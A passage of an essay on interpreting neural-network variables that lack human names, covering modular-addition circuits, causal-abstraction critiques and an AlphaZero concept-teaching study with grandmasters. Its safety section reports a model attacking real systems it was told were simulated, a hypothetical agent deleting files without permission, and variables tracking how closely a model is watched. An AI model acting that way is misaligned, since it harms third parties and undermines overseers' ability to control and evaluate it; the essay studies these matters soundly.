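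On the dial for frequency 42, each number sits 42/113 of a turn on from the one before, so 0 and 1 are far apart, while 0, 35, 70 and 105 are next to one another. A neuron that follows this dial responds in almost the same way to 0 and 35 but quite differently to 0 and 1. No ordinary word describes that kind of similarity, and anyone who saw only a list of the numbers that activated the neuron would struggle to think of one. But the claim that the network computes cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 42 is exact, and researchers can check it.

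### Checking the dials

If this account is right, the network's last step should take only ten quantities from its 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each dial. That step is a table of numbers, which Nanda and colleagues compared with the table that the formula implies. The part that did not fit was less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole. They also found that the sines and cosines of a + b accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the ten quantities.

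They then removed frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, and removing others did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70 per cent. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activity that lay along the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

The best test for missing concepts is to replace the network's internal variables with values computed from a human account of them, and Nanda and colleagues came close to doing this too. For 433 of the 512 neurons, they had a formula using waves of a single frequency that accounted for at least 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. When they overwrote all 433 with values from the formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. The other 79 neurons kept their own values, so the replacement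 was not quite complete, but the result makes it unlikely that the network needed a concept the researchers had missed.

The account in sines and cosines also helped explain a delay in how networks learn this task. They usually master the training pairs early on, then suddenly get the other pairs right thousands of training rounds later, a jump researchers call grokking. By following the five frequencies through training, Nanda and colleagues found that the dials took shape between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, which the test scores could not have shown because they had not yet improved. The scores jumped afterwards, as the network shed the answers it had memorised.

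### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some add in another way. The researchers call the method described above the Clock. It requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much information each position takes from the others. When the researchers held attention constant, the network still put the numbers on circles and learned to add, but without using the Clock.

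They call the method it used instead the Pizza. The network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, though closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All these pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all their midpoints fall on one straight line through the centre. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum fall on a different line, and these lines cut the disc into slices. The network can work out the sum from which line the midpoint is nearest to.

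The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the scores reflects this:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand factor is the Clock's score. The left-hand factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other. With a modulus of 7, the following pairs all have the sum 1, and the two methods give the right answer these scores:

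| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The researchers could therefore tell the methods apart by plotting the score of the right answer against a − b. In the network with constant attention, the score depended strongly on this difference. They also isolated one circle at a time in this network and compared all of its more than 200,000 output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

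A researcher who had thought only of the Clock would have found the circles they expected and a formula that accounted for three quarters of the variation, and could easily have mistaken the rest for noise. This is a very small-scale example of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. The better account used only school trigonometry, but according to Zhong and colleagues nobody had described it before.

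Researchers noticed that something was missing because the Clock hypothesis made a specific prediction that failed. If a network multiplies the two inputs, a small change to the position of a should generally affect the scores differently from a small change to the position of b. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the constant-attention network, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary one. A looser hypothesis, such as "the network uses circles to add", would have fit the results from both networks.

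Some networks trained to add two numbers fit neither known method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, put the numbers on nearly perfect circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these for later. Their standard for a circle was strict, so some of the networks that missed it may have used slightly distorted circles.

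### Shuffles and matrices

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

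They explained the results using representation theory. This branch of mathematics replaces each operation with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when c is right. If the operations are turns of a dial, the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. The trigonometry that Nanda and colleagues had found was therefore a special case of this method.

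The network for five cards used two sets of matrices. The first is +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The second consists of four-by-four tables. The sixteen numbers in each table have no individual meaning, because they change with the choice of axes. But by a standard result about permutations, the score they produce is the number of cards that c would put in the same place as the true answer would, minus one. The true answer scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 2.

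Here a mathematical hypothesis came first and led to a description that anyone who has shuffled cards can follow. The evidence for it resembled that for the dials. The two sets of scores explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, and when Chughtai and colleagues used only those scores, the test loss fell by 70 per cent. The lookup tables varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent ways, sixteen for the larger matrices and one for the sign.

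Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks which differed only in their random starting points learned different sets of matrices, though they shared the same general method. The coordinates used to study a variable in one network may therefore have no counterpart in another, even if both learned the same task from the same data.

The number of methods depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims in its title that there is a single algorithm, although its review of earlier work lists many differences. Some simple networks had used every available frequency, transformers had used far fewer, and changes to the training settings had produced different circuits. The Clock and the Pizza count as the same method if it is described only as turning numbers into angles and reading off the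 sum, but as different methods in a description detailed enough to show that only one of them fails on opposite pairs.

Work on the details has continued since Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse engineered. Three years after that claim, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the waves as established and tries to explain precisely how a trained network uses them to add and why training reliably produces them.

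All these accounts were new as hypotheses about networks, but they used old mathematics, such as representation theory, which dates from the nineteenth century. So the work on small networks shows that people can state and test a hypothesis before they have ordinary words for its variables, as long as they have some other exact language for them. It doesn't show that people could do the same where existing mathematics also lacks the terms they need. The tasks were also unusually easy to analyze, since the researchers knew the right answer to every problem and several ways to calculate it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis gets harder even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a known formula to look for. It instead measures general properties of the waves, such as whether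 a few frequencies dominate, which can show that there is structure but not what the structure does.

### Experimenting first and interpreting later

Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers establish that a variable exists and has an effect before trying to say what it means. They recommend this order because, given their argument about counting, some of a network's distinctions might have no description short enough to use.

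Researchers first locate a candidate variable, which may be a direction, a curved surface or a pattern across several layers. They have to write down a procedure that would let someone else find it again, and it has to appear across a defined range of inputs. Then they intervene on it, because finding a pattern isn't enough. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which dictionary features matched a recognisable property of the input but had little effect when the experimenters changed them.

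The interventions need controls, such as pushes of the same size in random directions. Suppose that pushing a language model's activations along the candidate direction changes its answers to 30 prompts out of 100. If a random push changes 28 answers, the model is probably just reacting to being disturbed. If random pushes change only 3, the effect seems specific to the candidate direction. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to check that the model still writes fluently, and to compare each result with the same model's undisturbed behaviour on the same input.

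Switching a variable off also takes thought, because a value of zero may not mean the variable is absent. Setting both coordinates of one of the addition network's dials to zero gives the centre of the circle, where none of the 113 numbers lies. The experiment would then test how the network responds to a state it never produces in normal use. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose a reference state and justify it.

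The effect that researchers measure can be as strange as the variable. One of the paper's examples is whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter *a*. But researchers have to choose the effect before the final test. Testing 1,000 variables against 1,000 effects takes a million comparisons, and if chance alone produces a striking result once in a thousand comparisons, about 1,000 results will be striking but meaningless. Under the proposal, researchers search one set of data and then test what they find on fresh data, using a procedure fixed in advance. They can report the result as a Bayes factor. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the candidate variable has an effect of its own as they are if context and general disturbance explain everything.

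After that, they describe the variable's geometry, such as how many dimensions it has and which of its states are close together. They may also look for a rule that combines two states into a third, and test it on cases they did not use to find it. They look for a meaning only after these steps. The variable becomes a candidate for an unfamiliar concept if attempts to describe its meaning keep failing or changing while its structure and effects stay the same.

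The work on modular addition followed much of this procedure before anyone had written it down. The unused frequencies served as controls, since removing them did no harm. The states lay on a circle and were combined by adding their angles. This needed little interpretation because people already know how a dial works. If the same measurements had produced a shape that nobody recognised, the researchers would have had a precise description but no concept for what it described.

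That outcome remains hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues give many examples, but all are imaginary, and the paper contains no confirmed case of any of them. In one, several of a model's internal states seem unrelated, yet swapping one for another has little effect on what follows, and nobody can say what the states have in common.

It might also be hard to recognize such a case. Descriptions may keep failing because a concept is foreign to people, or because nobody has thought of the right description yet. Before 2023, a network that used the Pizza algorithm could have met the conditions, because it had a stable structure with strong effects and the obvious description did not quite fit.

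### When any algorithm fits

This procedure relies mostly on intervention, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to worry about it. The paper critiques causal abstraction, in which researchers match interventions on a network with interventions on a proposed algorithm. To intervene on the network, they translate its activations into new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates between two inputs, and translate back. In most studies the translation is a rotation, so the swap follows straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, however complicated.

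Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the translation, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite strings of text are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and have, for each possible output, a state that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions hold well enough in practice for language models, though they acknowledge exceptions.

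The network that adds x, y and z shows roughly why this is possible. When an experimenter copies part of its run on 4, 7 and 9 into its run on 1, 2 and 3, an output of 15 counts as evidence that the copied part holds x + z. But suppose a layer holds only a serial number for each problem. A translator with a large enough codebook could use the serial number to identify the problem as 1 + 2 + 3 and write x + z = 4 as one of the new coordinates. After the swap changes the 4 to 13, the translator could look up the serial number of some problem whose total is 15 and put that back into the network. The network would then output 15, and the layer would seem to hold x + z. With different codebooks, the same layer would pass the test for x + y or y + z.

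In this example, the result comes entirely from the codebooks. Sutter and colleagues accept that the translations in their proof are a form of extreme overfitting, and that the proof doesn't show anyone could learn them from a limited amount of data, so they tried to learn such translations in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

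The researchers used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Flexible translations fitted the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, while their parameters were still random. These untrained models could not do the task, so they did not meet the conditions of the theorem. When the researchers allowed only rotations, the fit was nearly perfect only for the trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model's performance did.

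The flexible translations fit poorly, however, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the training sentences. In a different task, one of the candidate algorithms never got much above 50 per cent with any kind of translation, apparently because the translating network was too small. So in practice researchers can't yet fit every algorithm to every network. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers who allow only straight directions may miss variables that the network stores in some other form, while those who allow more flexible translations may learn very little from a good fit.

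Researchers disagree about how much they lose by insisting on straight directions. Sutter and colleagues read recent work as strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more cautious. It describes small networks that repeat sequences of symbols using layered "onion" structures that no straight direction captures, but it identifies no comparable example in a pretrained large language model where the variable also has a causal role. Straight directions can capture the dials of the addition network because each dial, though circular, lies in a flat plane defined by two such directions.

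The lack of examples in language models may partly reflect how researchers search. They mostly look along straight directions, and one reason to do so is that they could not trust the results of a more flexible search.

The problem seems worse for variables without names. Suppose a translation is meant to pick out whether the giver was named first or second. Everyone can agree that it should work on sentences with new names, so failing on them counts against it. But if a variable has no name, the translation is its only definition. If the translation then fails on new sentences, researchers can't tell whether it was wrong all along or whether those sentences fall outside the concept.

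This is a strong reason to keep the procedure for picking out an unnamed variable as simple as possible. It would also help to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, a control that Pierucci and colleagues do not include. If the search finds an equally good variable there, it probably created the variable.

### What designation gives and lacks

Researchers can use a variable that passes all these tests even if nobody can say what it means. For example, if it was active just before 90 of the 100 times an AI agent deleted files without permission, and hardly ever otherwise, they can set an alarm to go off when it becomes active. They can also suppress it and check whether the deletions become rarer. Pierucci and colleagues point out that scientists often measure and manipulate things before they can explain them, and suggest that containing an AI system may sometimes have to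 come before understanding it.

But the researchers would have little idea when the alarm was going to fail. By contrast, someone who knows that the Pizza uses midpoints on a single circle can do more than list the sums it has got wrong so far. They can work out, without running the network, that it will have trouble with pairs nearly opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues stripped their network down to one circle, its accuracy did fall to zero at particular values of a − b. The same reasoning applies to a modulus that nobody has tried. If researchers can only designate a variable, they have to assume that it will go on behaving as it has in similar cases, and they have no good way of knowing which cases are similar.

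An interpretation can be wrong and still lead to a definite prediction about untried pairs. Anyone who believed that the Pizza network used the Clock would have expected it to do equally well on every pair, and the first few opposite pairs would have shown them their mistake.

Pierucci and colleagues think this matters for AI safety because evaluators test only for dangerous properties that someone has thought to specify, such as deception, power seeking or deliberate underperformance. Evaluators know what these are and can design situations to bring them out. But a model might act on an internal variable that matches none of these properties, such as one that combines how closely people are watching, which tools it has and how near it is to finishing its task. The researchers suspect that this is more likely among agents that train together, because such training rewards signals that other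 agents can use, whether or not people can understand them.

Pierucci and colleagues use an investigation by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to illustrate how familiar descriptions can fall short. In 2026, Anthropic examined several tests in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup let them reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real systems and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not reliably stop the attacks, which counts against the natural explanation that the model attacked because it believed the systems were not real. Anthropic also warned against inferring what the model believed from what it had written. Pierucci and colleagues do not treat the episode as evidence of an unfamiliar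 concept, and some other ordinary explanation may well be right.

The safety argument is strongest as a point about which situations to test. Evaluators can notice that a model has deleted files without understanding why, but only if they have put it in a situation where it would delete them. Suppose it does so only when three unrelated conditions coincide, and each is present in one test scenario out of a hundred. All three will be present in about one scenario in a million, so a set of 1,000 scenarios has about one chance in a thousand of including such a scenario.

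Evaluators who knew what the internal variable tracked could write a scenario to activate it. If they could pick out the variable without knowing what it tracked, they could still search for inputs that activated it and observe how the model responded. This would be much better than testing at random, but the search would cover only the kinds of input the evaluators had thought to generate.

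## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Another way to study a variable that nobody can name is to show people examples of it and see whether they learn to use it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four of the world's strongest chess players, using concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the experiment that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". It gives some support to both parts of that description, but less than it first seems to.

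### Why chess suits the question

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so unlike a language model, it could not have picked up its concepts from human writing. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test for this reason. If AlphaZero and chess players share a concept, both presumably got it from the game.

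Players have also built up knowledge of chess over a long time, so researchers have a fairly good idea of what is in H, the set of human concepts. Researchers can measure playing strength with the Elo rating, which depends on results against other rated players. The best programs are much stronger than any person, so M, the machine's set of concepts, may contain something useful that H lacks.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore many continuations and choose a move. People play in a roughly similar way, noticing a few moves and then calculating where each one leads.

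McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already looked for human concepts in the network. They trained simple probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict features such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. Many of these probes worked well on the trained network and badly on the untrained one. During training, the piece values implied by the network's evaluations also came close to the ones beginners learn.

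These probes could only find concepts that somebody had already programmed. For most concepts, their accuracy rose through the early layers and then levelled off or fell, which suggests that the later layers were computing something else. When McGrath and colleagues split up the activations without labels, they could not explain most of what they found in the later layers, which is where Schut and colleagues searched.

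### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations, and look for the sparsest direction that meets certain constraints. A static concept is one that a single position can show. For these concepts, positions with the concept must score at least as high along v as positions without it. This requires positions labelled for the concept, so they used static concepts only to check the method. They tested the directions for the presence of a particular piece on positions not used in the search, and the constraint held 99 per cent of the time in the layer they relied on most.

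To find new concepts, they looked for dynamic ones, which appear over a sequence of moves. In driving, being on a motorway is static and accelerating is dynamic. AlphaZero's search provides the comparison that a person's labels would otherwise provide. From one starting position, the researchers take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and another line that it explored and rated as worse. They assume that some concept explains the preference and solve

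minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and v·z is the score along v. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality goes the other way.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. After one move they are (3, 2) in the preferred line and (2, 1) in the worse line, and after two moves they are (4, 1) and (3, 3). The zero direction would satisfy the inequality as it stands, so suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 higher. The direction (1, 0) meets this requirement, with scores of 3 against 2 after one move and 4 against 3 after two. Giving the second activation any weight would make ‖v‖₁ larger, because that activation is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two.

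The researchers compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, so that fewer directions would fit by accident. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it may have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also used only positions where the final AlphaZero and a version rated 75 Elo points lower chose different moves, hoping to find knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training. This gave them 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games against itself.

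Schut and colleagues assume that a single direction can explain a whole plan, though they accept that a plan may involve several concepts. Their method also does not show that AlphaZero uses the direction. They tested this for known strategic themes, such as placing a rook on an open file, by pushing the activations along the theme's direction, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. They do not report the same test for the new concepts.

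### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the directions found this way represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could help another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, then measured how often the two agreed on the best move in the rest.

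A student will probably improve by studying any of a stronger player's moves, so the researchers trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The students trained on a concept's positions improved more than this copy did, both on that concept and on random positions. The concept's positions therefore seem to have taught them something general as well.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The paper links that figure to the requirement that the student start with low agreement, so the figure does not measure how many concepts the student tried and failed to learn.

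The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from each into AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions covered nearly the same number of directions, 728 and 730. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

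For each concept, they then measured how accurately they could rebuild its direction from a given number of directions taken from the human games, and from the same number taken from AlphaZero's. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 2) and each set of games supplies one direction. If the human games supply (1, 0), the closest multiple of it is (1, 0) itself, with a squared error of 4. If AlphaZero's games supply (0.6, 0.8), the closest multiple is (1.32, 1.76), with a squared error of 0.16. The novelty score is the first error minus the second, or 3.84. A concept passed if its score was above zero for every number of directions they used.

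The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter is an indirect test of what people know. It compares positions from two sets of games after AlphaZero's network has processed them, and it doesn't measure any person's understanding. Grandmasters may know exactly what to do in a kind of position they seldom reach. A very small difference is also enough for a concept to pass the filter. If the human directions always left an error of 0.11 and AlphaZero's left 0.10, the concept would count as new.

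### The queen goes to c1

One position in the paper illustrates a surviving concept. It is White's move, and White's queen and both rooks are placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would play Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row and away from Black's king.

White has no way to break through, although the attack looks promising. From c1, White's queen can come out again on c4, and the other pieces can join it on the queenside. For example, if Black replies with queen to e5, White's queen goes to c4 and captures on c6 two moves later.

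In AlphaZero's main line, Black instead moves the king to g7. White puts the rooks on e1 and c2 and the bishop on a4, where it aims at c6. White's pawns then push back Black's rook and queen, the bishop captures on c6, and Black's queen recaptures. Finally, White moves a knight to b3, where it attacks Black's rook. AlphaZero rates White's position as better.

The plan is slow and seems to relieve the pressure on Black. A grandmaster who analysed the position with limited time chose Rxh5, thinking it was White's only way to equalise. Schut and colleagues suggest that people tend to keep attacking on the side where they started, while AlphaZero changes plans more readily.

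The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, though they warn that any such label oversimplifies. A player who read that label would still not know when to break off an attack and regroup. The researchers hoped that players would learn this from further examples.

### What the grandmasters did

The four players, named in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The concepts varied by player. They all worked at home, with no labels showing which puzzles belonged together.

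The players first spent about two hours choosing moves for 12 or 16 puzzles. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles. Finally, they had two hours for a new set of puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed that the reasoning was wrong.

| Player | Right before studying the solutions | Right afterwards |
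|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they got 13 out of 52 right (25 per cent) at first and 24 out of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average agrees with the published counts, but the standard error looks too small. With those counts, the usual standard error across 13 concepts would be at least about 0.32.

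The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random, which allows another check. The players got 37 puzzles right in all, 13 of them in the first phase. If they had learned nothing, a random split would have put 13 or fewer in the first phase only about 2 per cent of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its cause is harder to establish.

The players called various moves in the puzzles "clever", "something new" and "not natural". But one player, who had wanted to sacrifice a bishop, called AlphaZero's quiet pawn move "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective" and explained their own choice as too emotional. At least in that case, the player seems to have had the concept already but given it too little weight.

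### Other explanations for the improvement

The paper describes no control group for the grandmasters. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test. We therefore don't know how much the players would have improved without seeing examples of the concepts.

Practice alone probably explains little of the gain, since these players have spent their lives solving chess problems. A more serious possibility is that they learned what sort of answer the puzzles called for. Schut and colleagues picked positions where a slightly weaker AlphaZero had preferred another move, so the obvious move was often wrong. A player who noticed this from the solutions could do better on the final set by looking longer at odd, quiet moves. The researchers raise this possibility, but suggest that players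 at this level already look for such moves and so would be less affected.

There is some reason to take it seriously, because student networks trained on a concept's positions also improved on random positions. Grandmasters might likewise have picked up a general lesson from the puzzles. A general lesson may even have been easier to learn than a specific concept, since learning a concept required working out which four of the 12 unlabelled puzzles belonged together and then what they had in common.

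The players may also have learned to predict AlphaZero rather than to play better chess. In one puzzle, AlphaZero made a pawn move that led straight to a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also drew but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong, so nobody would play AlphaZero's move in practice. A player who realised that AlphaZero ignores such chances could score better by choosing moves they would rightly avoid against a human.

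AlphaZero's preferences can vary between training runs, even when no move has been shown to be better. McGrath and colleagues trained it several times from different random starting points and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Before any search, one run gave a knight move a probability of 92.8 per cent, while another gave a pawn move 89.2 per cent. Many experts consider the two moves equally good, so someone who learned to match one of these runs would be learning partly about that run rather than about chess. The puzzles in the grandmaster study did use search, which should reduce this problem. But the researchers did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, and they concede that one puzzle had many viable answers.

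At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play well, because he had co-authored McGrath and colleagues' study and analysed AlphaZero's games for it. This could have raised his score in the first phase or helped him understand the solutions, but readers can't tell which because the individual scores are anonymous.

Some features of the study, however, strengthen the evidence that the players learned. The players had to find an exact move in a new position, so they could not succeed by memorising solutions. They sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing another, so the scores may understate how much they learned.

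*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people learn a machine's chess concept and then predict whether it is present in new positions. Grandmasters taking such a test would sort a mixed set of positions by whether they fit the concept. If the positions that did not fit also called for quiet moves, a player who had only learned to look for quiet moves would do badly. It would also help to teach some players one concept and test them on another. If they improved just as much on the concept they had not studied, they had learned something general.

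### Whether the concepts were new

One example shows why it is hard to say whether these concepts were new. On the puzzles for one concept, a grandmaster improved from none right out of four to two. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and is better, because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6. The trade looks bad because players count a queen as worth nine points and the other two pieces together as worth six, and White would be losing if the pawn had not moved to h6.

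Schut and colleagues say that the concepts discovered in AlphaZero often combine or apply familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. Players already knew about provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing the queen, but the way AlphaZero combined these ideas surprised Schut and colleagues, including its sacrifice of the queen for long-term advantage rather than immediate gain.

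The paper includes such combinations in M − H. But if a concept is a reusable distinction, a combination is new only if it separates positions that people could not tell apart before. "Positions where provoking h6 makes a later queen sacrifice work" would meet that standard if players could not previously recognise such positions, though it would still be a mild case because it can be stated in existing chess terms.

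It is also unclear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. In another puzzle, White prepares to advance a pawn on the side where White's own king stands, which players usually avoid because it exposes the king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but that description fits much of good chess. They acknowledge that it may not be obvious what makes these examples a distinct concept for AlphaZero.

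To understand the new concepts better, they drew a graph linking them to concepts with human labels, using a statistical test of whether one concept's score helped to predict another's. This concept had links to "space" and "recapture". But the graph contained 29 per cent of all possible links, so a link on its own is not very informative.

AlphaZero may also use the same concepts as people but weight them differently. Schut and colleagues observe that it gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and they think it also differs from people in which concepts it treats as important in which positions. A player could learn this by adjusting a few habits, without learning any new concepts.

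*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) goes further and argues that the existing vocabulary of chess is at least approximately sufficient for any single position. In mathematics, however, a single problem can require a concept that the solver does not yet have. A classic example is whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying different placements doesn't settle the question. The solution is to consider the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the rest. If chess rarely requires a new concept like this, it is a convenient place to measure learning but perhaps a poor place to look for very unfamiliar concepts.

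### Concepts the study could not find

The 2023 preprint's abstract describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the experiment supports this only for the concepts that passed the filters. Suppose AlphaZero had 1,000 machine-only concepts, 900 of which no person could ever learn. If the teachability filter removed those 900, the grandmasters would see only concepts from the remaining 100, and the results would be the same as if the 900 did not exist.

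The filter tests whether an earlier version of the teacher network can learn the concept, so it may accept concepts that people can't learn and reject some they would find easy. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) applies the same definition of a concept, as something useful and teachable, to a network that solves logic problems. The researchers taught the concepts to a simpler network, which performed as well as the original with 91 per cent fewer constants. This is good evidence that one network can teach another, but not that a person could learn from either.

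So the grandmasters could in principle have met an untranslatable concept, and they failed to improve on five of the 13 they were taught. But these failures are weak evidence of untranslatability, because the players had only a few examples of each concept and about an hour to study them all. In the first phase, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, which gains space for White instead of trying to win back a pawn. The grandmaster read AlphaZero's analysis and found it convincing, but in the final phase rejected a move that Schut and colleagues attribute to the same concept. Perhaps the grandmaster needed more examples, or perhaps the two positions have less in common than the researchers thought.

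The search also misses concepts that AlphaZero does not encode linearly, or that affect its choice of move without being part of a plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a subset of the possible concepts. The experiment therefore provides evidence that humans may be able to learn some machine-only concepts, but almost no evidence about how many they cannot learn.

### Other engines and the game of Go

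Nobody appears to have repeated the study with other players. Repeating it exactly would be difficult because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Researchers have often used Leela Chess Zero instead, an open-source program built on the same design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea of dynamic concepts to Leela. The researchers trained a dictionary to bring out features that differ between lines of play, and sorted the features they could interpret into a taxonomy. These features could be candidates for another teaching experiment, but the paper does not test whether players can learn them.

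Work on Leela also gives a reason to check whether a concept affects the moves a program plays. Researchers have found that Leela's network looks ahead to some extent without a separate search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override this look-ahead. A network can therefore compute something relevant to a position without it determining the move. Schut and colleagues report pushing activations only along the directions of known themes, so the new AlphaZero concepts still need this check.

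A machine's chess concepts may also be narrower than they appear. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the grandmaster study used only standard chess. The paper examines a different network that plays standard chess at a rating of 2750 but plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. If AlphaZero's concepts were similarly tied to familiar arrangements, a grandmaster might learn one that works in the test puzzles but fails elsewhere.

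In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use this kind of generalisation to judge explanations of chess moves, scoring each one by how well the motif it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models score badly when asked for an explanation directly, because they often describe surface details of the board. Their method, BinProp, has the same models look for properties present in one continuation and absent from another, much as Schut and colleagues compared lines of play. BinProp nearly tripled the average score, and it also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

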